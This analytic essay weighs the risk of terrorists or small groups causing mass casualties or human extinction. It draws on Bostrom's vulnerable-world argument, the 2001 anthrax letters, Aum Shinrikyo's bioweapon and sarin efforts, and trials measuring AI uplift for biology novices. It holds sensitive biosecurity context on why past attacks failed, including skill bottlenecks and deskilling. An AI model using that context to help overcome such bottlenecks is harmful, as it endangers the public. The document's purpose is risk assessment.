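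Finally, a small group has few members who could refuse. If each person has a 90 per cent chance of cooperating, a plan that needs three people goes ahead 73 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for one that needs ten. Someone working alone needs nobody's agreement. Members of a violent group have usually chosen to join, so they are probably less likely to refuse than conscripts or civil servants.

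However, Kallenborn and Ackerman think that a single person would find it much harder than a group to endanger humanity, and a group needs a reason that all its members share. Family loyalty, romance or a love of excitement can draw people into ordinary terrorism, but few would go along with killing everybody for such reasons. That leaves ideology as the shared reason, and there are far fewer ideologies that call for the end of the world than private reasons for wanting it.

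### Easy nukes

Bostrom makes the case for worrying about small actors by asking what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough to make a nuclear bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". A bomb that used the chain reaction turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce.

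Szilard would have seen that he had to keep the discovery secret. But other physicists would soon have made it too, and he could hardly have persuaded them to stop publishing without telling them why. If he and Einstein had convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories, universities would have closed their physics departments without a public explanation. The dismissed physicists would have wondered what the secret was, and some would have worked it out and told their friends. Scientists in other countries would have made the discovery themselves.

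The authorities could then try to remove the materials. Civilization can hardly do without metal, but a government might ban glass and seize batteries, and people would probably accept this after a few cities had been destroyed. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, people abandon their cities, live without glass or electricity, and put up with informers, police raids and summary executions. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build more. Survivors would still remember how the bomb worked, so the danger would return once they could make glass and electricity again.

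In this story, the cities would be destroyed even if every government behaved responsibly. The story doesn't establish that any real technology is so cheap and destructive. Bostrom only hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

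The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

1. **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose the act.
2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require countries to cooperate, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
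3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The few people who would cause a catastrophe if they could are called the apocalyptic residual. They can do harm only because the police can't stop every attempt, and weak policing would matter much less without them. The lack of global governance matters because even a country that supervised its laboratories perfectly would be exposed to a disease from a country that didn't.

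The more people an attack can kill, the fewer people need to be capable of carrying it out before it threatens civilization. Suppose the threshold is 1.2 billion deaths, or 15 per cent of humanity, and that one in a million people capable of an attack would attempt it and succeed. If each attack killed a million people, reaching the threshold would take 1,200 attacks, and therefore about 1.2 billion capable people. If a single attack could kill 1.2 billion, a million capable people would be enough to expect one such attack. This is why Bostrom puts a technology that lets almost anyone destroy a city in the same category as one that lets a small trained team start a plague that kills billions.

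### One in a million

Bostrom remarks that if only one in a million of the actors who could launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do so, it wouldn't be very alarming that a handful of them had the ability. The formula for at least one catastrophe, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, shows how quickly this comfort disappears as the number of able actors grows. With *p* at one in a million, the results are:

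| Able actors | Chance that at least one would act |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0009% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | more than 99.99% |

Nine states have nuclear weapons, but the one-in-a-million chance that an able actor attempts an attack is an invented figure, and nobody knows the true one. If it were one in a billion, the chance of at least one attempt among a million able actors would be only 0.1 per cent. Attempts can also fail. At the one-in-a-million rate, a million able actors would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one attempt, but if only one attempt in a hundred worked, the chance of a successful attack would be about 1 per cent.

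The table probably understates the risk from governments too. The nuclear experts' median forecast for nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people was equivalent to about 0.24 per cent a year. If the table's rates are yearly, that is more than 250 times its figure for nine actors, because governments have ordinary motives for striking first and also make mistakes. The arithmetic therefore supports the claim that spreading the ability to many people would be dangerous even if nearly all of them were decent, but it can't show that small actors are more dangerous than governments now.

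People who mean no harm can also make mistakes. Torres imagines a world of 10 billion people in which only 500 have a button that would destroy it, and each has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. The chance that somebody does so within ten years is more than 99 per cent. These numbers are also made up, but the example illustrates a weakness in any policy aimed only at malicious people, because an amateur who releases a dangerous microbe by accident has no motive for the police to discover.

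### Motives for ending the world

Torres argues that anyone who would deliberately cause human extinction must be both suicidal, because they would die too, and omnicidal, which here means wanting every other human being to die. Most terrorists do not meet both conditions. The Irish Republican Army, for example, wanted a united Ireland, which human extinction would have made impossible. Torres's article on who would destroy the world also puts the Islamic State among the groups that need a surviving world, since it wanted to rule the Middle East. But *Agential Risks* lists it among apocalyptic movements with something close to an omnicidal creed, because its followers expected a final battle near the Syrian town of Dabiq to set off the end of days. Both descriptions are partly true, which suggests that a group's stated beliefs are an uncertain guide to what it would do with a weapon.

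Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three families of ideology that could unite a group around destroying the world. Followers of one, which they call cathartic utopianism, believe that the world is corrupt and that a better one will replace it after a cataclysm. Most prepare and wait. The danger comes from those who, like the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, think they must start the cataclysm themselves. In the United States, a white supremacist commune called the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord stored cyanide in the 1980s to poison city water supplies, which its members hoped would hasten the return of the Messiah. The commune surrendered in 1985 after federal agents besieged it.

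Extreme environmentalists may instead want humanity to die out for the sake of other species. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto describes people as a "virus" and a "cancer" to be removed from the planet. In 1989 the *Earth First! Journal* printed an appeal for research on a virus that would kill only humans. The Finnish writer Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitating if pressing a button would kill millions. Such statements are much easier to write than to act on, and Linkola himself spent his life as a fisherman and writer.

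Two Chicago college students founded a group called RISE around 1971. Kallenborn and Ackerman report that it aimed to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened survivors. The founders grew bacteria for this purpose, but recruits reported them to the police. RISE needed a habitable planet afterwards, so it would have had no use for a weapon that made the Earth unliveable.

Other environmentalists want to destroy civilization but not the species. Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995 and called for a revolution against the industrial system. He would fail Torres's test for extinction, but a person with his aims and a much better weapon might still devastate civilization. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, by contrast, wants people to die out but rejects violence.

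The third ideology seeks to end all suffering. Negative utilitarianism is the moral theory that people should aim above all to reduce suffering, whereas ordinary utilitarianism also counts happiness. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart argued against the theory on the grounds that it would approve of a "benevolent world-exploder" who killed everybody painlessly, because nobody would be left to suffer. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had adopted the idea when they wrote in 2023. In May 2025, however, a 25-year-old Californian named Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and injuring four people. He had left statements objecting that nobody consents to being born. He attacked only one building, but he held a similar philosophy and was willing to die for it.

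Many killers have little or no ideology. Torres calls them idiosyncratic actors and thinks they may be the most numerous type. Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold murdered thirteen people at Columbine High School in 1999, and would have killed many more if their propane bombs had worked. Torres argues that they would probably have pressed a button that destroyed the world, but this is a guess. Someone who hates his school may not want to kill strangers in other countries, and attackers who want revenge or fame usually need survivors to know what they did.

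No notable group has combined suicide with omnicide, as Torres acknowledges. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who killed themselves in March 1997 attacked no one else, and Aum Shinrikyo expected its own followers to survive. This is reassuring about extinction but less so about smaller catastrophes, because an attacker who hopes to survive can still want to kill a billion people. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, later separated attackers' aims from their motives and listed four aims: killing much of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction, which is the only one that requires the attacker to want everyone dead.

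### Why skill and malice have rarely met

Amodei argues that no such person has killed millions because the motive and the ability to do so rarely occur together. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a stable, disciplined personality, and so has a great deal to lose. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but lacks the patience and training for anything on a larger scale. Amodei thinks ability and motive may even be negatively correlated, so that skilled people are less likely than others to want to kill at random.

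He fears that AI could break this link by guiding an untrained person through the work over weeks or months, much as a technical support line helps a customer to fix a computer. This would increase both the number of people with the ability and the share of them who would use it for mass murder. Suppose that 100,000 people have the necessary skill and one in 10 million of them would use it in this way. The chance that at least one would do so is about 1 per cent. If AI gave the same ability to 10 million other people who were no more malicious than the experts, the chance would be about 63 per cent. If one in a million of them would do it, because they are ordinary people and not a disciplined elite, the chance would be almost 100 per cent. These figures are invented, and they hold only if AI can supply the missing skill.

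Amodei took the starting point of this argument from *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay he had read when it came out. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned that the coming technologies of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare raw materials. He feared "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", made worse because organisms and tiny robots could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He had come across a passage by Kaczynski in a book about intelligent machines and was disturbed to find some merit in it. Joy wrote that people were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

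Joy expected knowledge alone to be enough for mass destruction. More than 25 years later, the self-copying robots he feared don't exist, and biology still depends on practical skill that people can't just look up. Amodei accepts this but thinks AI may provide the skill as well as the knowledge. He rejects Joy's proposal to give up whole fields of research. Fortune (2026) notes that Amodei has been warning for years that AI could help people develop biological or chemical weapons.

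It's doubtful that ability and motive are negatively correlated among terrorists in general. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog found that engineers were strongly overrepresented among violent Islamists. Amodei replies that if an attack requires skill, the people who carry it out will be skilled, even if most skilled people don't want to attack anyone. He is right that evidence from successful attackers alone can't settle whether the two are correlated. But this also means that his claim of a negative correlation rests mainly on a plausible picture of what scientists are like.

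Amodei thinks a better objection is that people who could kill millions with AI's help may still choose not to. Disease is slow, can infect the attacker and can't be aimed at particular victims, so it may not appeal to someone with fantasies about soldiers and guns. He doesn't expect an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but he thinks this reluctance is flimsy protection because the kinds of murder people commit change over time. Serial killers were common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shooters became more common later, apparently because murderers copied one another and not because of any new technology. If he is right, the one-in-a-million figure in the table isn't fixed, and one well-publicized attack could raise it.

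### The 2001 anthrax letters

Some people already have the skill and materials because a government gave them both. In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. At least 22 people contracted anthrax and five died. About 10,000 more took antibiotics as a precaution, and a contaminated mail centre in New Jersey stayed closed until March 2005.

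According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the FBI and postal inspectors spent seven years and more than 600,000 hours looking for the sender and examined over 1,000 possible suspects. In August 2002 it became widely known that one of them was Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the US Army's infectious disease research institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Genetic analysis later cleared him, and in 2008 the government agreed to pay him a settlement worth $5.8 million. By then investigators had traced the spores to a flask created and maintained by Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the same institute. They ruled out everyone else with access to it and concluded that he had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

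The Department of Justice proposed a motive for Ivins that doesn't fit any of the ideologies above. It thought that his life's work had seemed likely to fail unless something unexpected happened, and that he also faced public criticism and felt abandoned in his personal life. Amodei names Ivins as one of the rare skilled people who turn to violence, and assumes that a career normally gives a scientist a reason to behave. If the prosecutors were right, though, fear of losing his career was part of what led Ivins to murder.

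They may not have been right about him. The FBI asked the National Research Council to review its science, and the committee confirmed that the spores belonged to the Ames strain. But according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the committee also found that the scientific evidence could not establish where the spores came from. Good Morning America reports that the flask could not have been the immediate source, because somebody must have grown more spores before mailing them, and that the data didn't rule out other sources. The committee's chair told the Associated Press (2011) that the evidence was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated".

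The genetic match depended on mutations that investigators found in both the letters and the flask. In 2007, an FBI team recommended experiments to test whether the same mutations might arise elsewhere, but PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* reports that nobody carried them out. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), a congressional audit, found the genetic tests generally valid but criticized the lack of a common standard for the laboratories that developed them. It took no position on Ivins's guilt. The Associated Press's *GAO Says FBI's Anthrax Investigation Was Flawed* (2014) reports that many of his former colleagues doubted he could have made the powder.

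The case against Ivins also included circumstantial evidence, such as unusual hours in the laboratory shortly before each mailing, so doubts about the genetics don't clear him. The lesson about insiders doesn't depend on his guilt, because the sender almost certainly got the Ames strain from a laboratory, directly or through somebody else. The strain came from a single outbreak in Texas in 1981, went to the Army's institute, and has never appeared in a recorded natural outbreak since. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and kept the strain for defensive research, but its restraint as a state didn't bind everyone with access to the strain.

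Nuclear weapons are harder for one insider to misuse. Kallenborn and Ackerman think their coded locks probably prevent a single person from launching one, although an insider could help outsiders break into the computer systems. They also describe how a group could use a state's arsenal without controlling it, by attacking one nuclear power and planting evidence against a rival. They consider this unreliable because it would work only at a tense moment and if leaders reacted as the group hoped. But the anthrax letters carried the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great", and for years investigators couldn't tell whether a foreign state had sponsored them. After an attack that killed millions, a government might not wait that long to retaliate.

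## Why terrorists may be unable or unwilling to destroy the world

The anthrax letters killed five people, far fewer than many experts had feared. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted in the years after the attack that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. More than thirty years after the subway attack, no terrorist has killed thousands of people with any of these weapons. Sceptics think this is because very few terrorists want to kill on such a scale, and those who do can't manage it.

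### Why most terrorists need survivors

In 1975 Brian Jenkins, an analyst at RAND, asked whether terrorists would ever use nuclear weapons. Miller's *Catastrophe Update* quotes Jenkins's conclusion that terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". Groups of that time, such as the Irish Republican Army and the Basque separatists of ETA, had political demands and killed to draw attention to them. Jenkins later told PBS that "terrorism is aimed at the people watching". Killing everyone would leave nobody to frighten or persuade, and too many deaths may turn a group's own supporters against it. In August 1998 the Real IRA, which opposed the peace agreement in Northern Ireland, killed 29 people with a car bomb in Omagh. The attack appalled Irish nationalists as well as others, and the group declared a ceasefire within weeks.

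Almost twenty years after Jenkins's remark, Bruce Hoffman, whom he had mentored at RAND, challenged it. Hoffman argued that people who kill for religious reasons may see killing as a sacred duty and so not need the public's sympathy. Al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, supported his argument, and Jenkins came to accept that many terrorists now wanted a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead. *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (2010), Middle East Quarterly's review of Jenkins's book on nuclear terrorism, notes his reminder that al-Qaeda's leaders had spoken of creating an "American Hiroshima". In 2002 the group's spokesman, Suleiman Abu Ghaith, claimed a right to kill four million Americans.

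Al-Qaeda still needed people watching, however, because it hoped to win Muslims over to its cause. In 2005 its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, warned the head of its Iraqi branch that ordinary Muslims would not accept his filmed beheadings and his attacks on Shia civilians. In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?*, Jenkins (2008) suggested that American leaders tell terrorists that a nuclear attack would endanger their own constituencies. This could work only on groups that have a constituency, but most do. Needing supporters is therefore a strong reason for most groups not to cause human extinction, which would kill those supporters too. It is a much weaker reason not to kill a few million foreigners, which al-Qaeda might have considered a victory.

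Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people would choose to exterminate humanity. If one person in a million would, there would be 8,000 such people worldwide, but only about nine in a metropolitan area of nine million, and they wouldn't know one another. Anyone trying to assemble a team would have to sound out strangers about mass murder. If each stranger had a 1 per cent chance of going to the police, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one in a group of 100 would do so. The internet makes it easier for such people to meet, but it also makes it easier for the police to pose as one of them.

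A leader can avoid this problem by recruiting people for something harmless and changing their aims later, as the leader of Aum Shinrikyo did.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is probably the sceptics' best case, because it had much of what terrorists usually lack. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is based largely on interviews with former members of the group, some of them on death row.

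Asahara Shoko, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. It became a religious movement, Aum Shinrikyo, with about 1,300 members by July 1987 and about 4,000 by the end of 1989. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its Japanese membership at about 10,000 by 1995. According to Bleek, the group also controlled about two dozen properties in Japan and had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It could afford to spend millions of dollars on its weapons programmes.

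The cult's early teaching forbade killing. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a religious exercise, and the leaders secretly burned the body to avoid bad publicity. The next year they strangled a member who knew about the death and wanted to leave, and then murdered a lawyer working for members' families, his wife and their one-year-old son. In early 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara received 1,783 votes out of roughly half a million. After that he decided that ordinary people weren't worth saving and ordered his lieutenants to obtain a biological weapon.

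None of Aum's leaders seems to have resisted the change from killing individuals to killing at random. Some had felt distress after the early murders, but the cult isolated them until the distress passed. Members who refused orders risked death. This is evidence against relying on subordinates to refuse monstrous orders, and it means Aum's failures had little to do with conscience.

Aum Shinrikyo also had educated members. Endo Seiichi, who ran the biological work, had been a graduate student at Kyoto University's virus research centre. Nakagawa Tomomasa was a doctor, Tsuchiya Masami had a master's degree in chemistry, and Murai Hideo was a physicist who had done research at a steel company. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) refers to the group's "impressive resources".

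The biological programme still failed completely. In 1990 the cult sprayed what it believed to be a deadly toxin from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities didn't notice. One follower slipped into a vat of the product and nearly drowned, but had no symptoms of poisoning. The cult tried again in 1993 with anthrax, first from the roof of a building it owned in a residential district. The neighbours complained about the smell, and some birds and pets may have died, but no people did. According to Bleek, Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

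Aum Shinrikyo had more success with chemical weapons. The cult killed people with the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The subway attack killed 13 people and sent about 6,000 to hospital. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), the two attacks together killed 20. A month after the subway attack, Timothy McVeigh, who had one main accomplice, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb. A terrorist who only wants to kill many people has easier ways to do it than the ones Aum chose.

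A lack of practical skill partly explains why a rich group with five years to work did so badly. Endo had trained on viruses but was trying to grow bacteria, and he knew more about the theory than the practice. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented the findings. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium, and that even with one, several other obstacles would probably have stopped it.

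Secrecy made the lack of skill harder to fix. Aum couldn't advertise for a bacteriologist, so it gave the work to whichever trusted insider seemed closest to qualified. It also built equipment it could have bought, because a purchase might attract attention. When an attack failed, nobody could ask an outside expert whether the problem was the sprayers, as Endo claimed, or the bacteria, as others did.

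Rank mattered more than competence in the cult. Endo kept his position despite repeated failures because he ranked high in its religious order and was good at raising money. Tsuchiya, the trained chemist, ranked low. When he objected in 1994 that the leaders had chosen the worse of two production methods, Murai reprimanded him and the cult used that method anyway. According to CNAS, leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara.

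The police were very slow to investigate Aum, even after finding a cult badge in the murdered lawyer's home. But Aum dismantled its facilities more than once because it feared a search, and it rushed the subway attack because it expected a raid. Groups that want more ambitious weapons have to stay hidden for longer. Danzig and colleagues estimate that a conventional bomb takes days to make, a chemical weapon weeks, a biological weapon months and a nuclear weapon years.

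### RISE and al-Qaeda

RISE, a Chicago group that wanted to repopulate the Earth with its own members, had almost none of Aum's advantages. Its founders, Allen Schwandner and Stephen Pera, were 19 and 18. In *Toxic Terror* (2000), W. Seth Carus found that they first planned to kill nearly everyone, then only people in the states around Chicago, and finally settled on contaminating the city's water supply with bacteria. Two recruits went to the police in January 1972. Officials said that normal water treatment would have killed the bacteria. Schwandner and Pera fled while on bail and ended up in Cuba.

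Al-Qaeda had money, training camps and, in Afghanistan, a host government that left it alone. Jamal al-Fadl, a former member, told a New York court in 2001 that the group had tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s for $1.5 million. The seller may well have been a swindler. In August 2001 Osama bin Laden and Ayman al-Zawahiri discussed nuclear weapons with two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, neither of whom was a weapons designer. There is no public evidence that al-Qaeda ever came close to having a bomb.

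Al-Qaeda's work on biological weapons began with the same American warnings that Asahara dismissed as a trick. In a 1999 message, Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. He took on a Pakistani microbiologist, but the arrangement didn't last. Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a degree in biology, then spent several months of 2001 working on anthrax near Kandahar. The American invasion ended the project, and Malaysia arrested him that December. He doesn't appear to have produced a usable weapon, although an official American inquiry concluded in 2005 that al-Qaeda's biological programme was further along than intelligence agencies believed before the war.

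All three groups needed skilled people they could trust. Aum trusted its insiders, but they lacked the right skills. RISE recruited beyond its founders, and some of the recruits informed on the group. Al-Qaeda hired a qualified outsider but couldn't keep him. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that the problem is general, because scientists learn delicate laboratory work by working alongside people who have already mastered it, and secrecy and mistrust hinder this. Even the Soviet programme, with tens of thousands of staff, struggled to move work between sites.

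### Attack, sabotage and overreaction

Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three pathways by which terrorists could cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilization.

The most obvious way terrorists could destroy the world is an existential attack. Biology is the only existing technology with which they think a small group could plausibly do this by itself, because organisms reproduce and contagious ones spread. A biological attack on this scale would take scientific expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist group, or even a state-sponsored one. They don't believe that terrorists could steal or build enough nuclear weapons, so a group would have to trick states into using theirs. They also consider machines that don't exist yet, such as self-copying nanorobots and an artificial superintelligence, an AI better than people at every mental task. How easily terrorists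 could build a superintelligence would depend on whether it took a huge data centre or only a laptop. A more exotic possibility is that an insider at a space agency could turn a test of asteroid deflection into a collision with the Earth, which would require great skill and getting past every check on the asteroid's path.

An existential spoiler is an attack that stops other people from preventing a catastrophe. *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, by Kallenborn and Ackerman and published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, gives the example of a cult leader who drives a truck bomb into the rocket that would have diverted an asteroid about to hit the Earth. Such an attack takes little skill, but it works only if a catastrophe is already on its way and there is no time for a second attempt to prevent it. Bombing a climate summit, for example, would only postpone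 the summit.

Sabotaging a defence against a disaster also can't add more risk than the disaster itself poses. Asteroids more than a kilometre wide hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance per century, so even a saboteur who was certain to succeed would add no more risk than that. Sabotage is more worrying where the underlying danger is greater, as with peace talks between two nuclear states already at war.

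Systemic harm, the remaining pathway, comes mainly from how governments react to terrorism. After an attack with an engineered disease, they might restrict biological research so severely that scientists couldn't respond to a later pandemic. They might devote so much money and attention to terrorists that they neglected worse dangers. Or they might remove the safeguards from a powerful AI to hunt down the attackers. Kallenborn and Ackerman also suggest that frightened governments might introduce surveillance of everyone, which a dictator could later use. The terrorists need not intend any of this and may need hardly any technical ability.

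A small attack with ordinary weapons has already led two nuclear states to mobilize against each other. On 13 December 2001, five gunmen attacked India's parliament and killed nine people. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and moved hundreds of thousands of soldiers to the border. Pakistan did the same, and both countries stayed mobilized for about ten months. No war followed, which supports Kallenborn and Ackerman's view that this pathway depends heavily on circumstances. But it is the only one of the three on which terrorists have already made some progress.

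They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to bring about either outcome in the near or medium term. They don't give a probability, and they accept that future technology might lower the barriers considerably. Their article appeared in August 2023, before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. It discusses AI mostly as a hypothetical superintelligence, and hardly at all as an assistant that might supply the skills Endo lacked. Their judgement about the near term may still be right, but it isn't evidence about the newer systems.

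### Thorstad on high estimates

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks many writers greatly exaggerate the chance of an existential catastrophe from biology. He criticizes Toby Ord, among others. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 30 from an engineered pandemic and 1 in 10,000 from a natural one. The 1 in 30 estimate covers accidents and attacks by states as well as terrorism.

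In his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, Thorstad argues that there is little evidence for estimates this high. No known disease has come close to overcoming the natural barriers and human countermeasures that protect humanity. Hardly any group has wanted to cause human extinction, and many specialists in biology and biosecurity doubt that terrorists could. Thorstad thinks anyone who still gives a high estimate owes readers a detailed argument, and he is unwilling to take that argument on trust even when the details are said to be too dangerous to publish.

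He also notices a pattern he calls a "regression to the inscrutable". Estimates of existential risk tend to be low for dangers that scientists can study well, such as asteroids, and high for those they can't, such as engineered diseases and AI. The poorly understood dangers may really be worse, but there might also just be less evidence to keep the estimates low.

Forecasters with good records are closer to Thorstad's view than to Ord's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave about a 0.01 per cent chance that an engineered disease would cause human extinction by 2100. Ord's estimate is more than 300 times as high, although it also includes catastrophes that leave survivors. The same forecasters gave about a 0.8 per cent chance that an engineered disease would kill more than a tenth of humanity. Thorstad's doubts about extinction don't rule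 out this smaller catastrophe.

Thorstad's demand for evidence is reasonable, but withholding dangerous details makes both true and false claims harder to check. A lack of published evidence is therefore less informative here than in most other fields.

### Why past failures may be a poor guide

The record of failure is short. If Aum, RISE and al-Qaeda had each had a one-in-four chance of succeeding, all three would still have failed 42 per cent of the time. Kallenborn and Ackerman add that failed attempts may differ from the one that eventually succeeds, so studying them could be misleading. Sceptics answer that these groups did not come close to succeeding. Aum's biological work seems to have gone wrong at the start, and it would probably have gone wrong again later.

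The cult's chemical work came closer to a much larger attack. Danzig and colleagues believe more people would have died in the subway if the cult had not destroyed its purer sarin a few months earlier for fear of discovery. Nakagawa told them that the cult would have achieved mass production within a few more years. They compare the danger to Russian roulette, with most chambers empty but some loaded. Sarin doesn't spread from person to person, so even a far better attack would not have threatened civilization. But the cult's persistence should worry a sceptic, because it kept changing its methods and returning to the work after failures.

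Aum also worked with the tools of the early 1990s. Better tools reduce the training that biological work requires, which Kallenborn and Ackerman call "deskilling". At iGEM, an annual competition, hundreds of teams of school and university students engineer organisms, and the winning entries would have needed experienced professionals in advanced laboratories only a few years earlier. When a project has many steps, small improvements at each one can greatly raise the chance of completing it. In Sandberg and Nelson's example, an attacker who has a 50 per cent chance of completing each of ten steps succeeds about 0.1 per cent of the time. If better tools raise the chance to 70 per cent a step, the attacker succeeds 2.8 per cent of the time, or nearly 29 times as often.

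Experts disagree about how far this has gone. Some experts cited by Kallenborn and Ackerman think the fears are overblown because technical obstacles persist, while the National Academies found serious bottlenecks but expected scientists to overcome most of them in time. Unlike terrorists, student teams also have teachers, open laboratories and no reason to hide.

The number of people with relevant training is also growing, and the number of dangerous people will grow with it unless the share who want to commit mass murder falls. Better tools could also undermine the sceptics' argument about motive, because the difficulty of finding several people who want to kill everyone protects the world only while the work needs several people. If one person had been able to do what Aum's inner circle attempted, there would have been no recruits to inform the police or superior to overrule the chemist.

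## Whether AI puts mass destruction within reach of small groups

If Aum Shinrikyo had had access to a capable AI system in 1990, Endo could have asked it why his bacteria were harmless, and the cult would not have needed to confide in an outside expert. People who worry about AI misuse have roughly this scenario in mind.

AI could make such a group capable of mass destruction only if it provided real uplift, meaning that people could cause more harm with it than with the tools they would otherwise have. Endo's failure suggests that facts anyone can find in a library provide almost none, so AI would have to help with practical work. The group would also need access to the system despite its developer's efforts to keep attackers from using it.

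Finally, the harm would have to spread beyond one place. A truck bomb causes a single explosion, however well the attack is planned, but contagious diseases and malicious software can spread. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, caused roughly $10 billion of damage around the world, but it isn't known to have killed anyone. Most research on how AI might help small groups to kill millions is therefore about disease.

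### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

AI systems have been good at written biology tasks for some time. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues put difficult questions about laboratory problems to expert virologists and AI models. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of the experts, even on questions chosen to match each expert's speciality. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that people who used the model to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

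*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of knowledge helps a beginner to do the work. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI. The researchers then gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3 and the Claude 4 models. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally screen dangerous biological questions.

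The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together simulated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus they worked with was harmless. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

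The main outcome was success at all three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) achieved this, so AI made no detectable difference. AI did seem to help with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, though chance could explain a gap of that size. People with AI also got further on average before they failed, and the AI group had the higher completion rate in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

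Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which estimates how probable different sizes of effect are. Their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI somewhat reducing the chance of success and with AI more than doubling it. They had not planned this analysis, which is a reason to give it less weight than the main result.

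The participants' experience helps explain why such strong models helped so little. The models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose pieces of DNA and chemicals, and novices can't easily spot such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what careful technique looks like. Participants who used AI more were no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Over the weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less helpful, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

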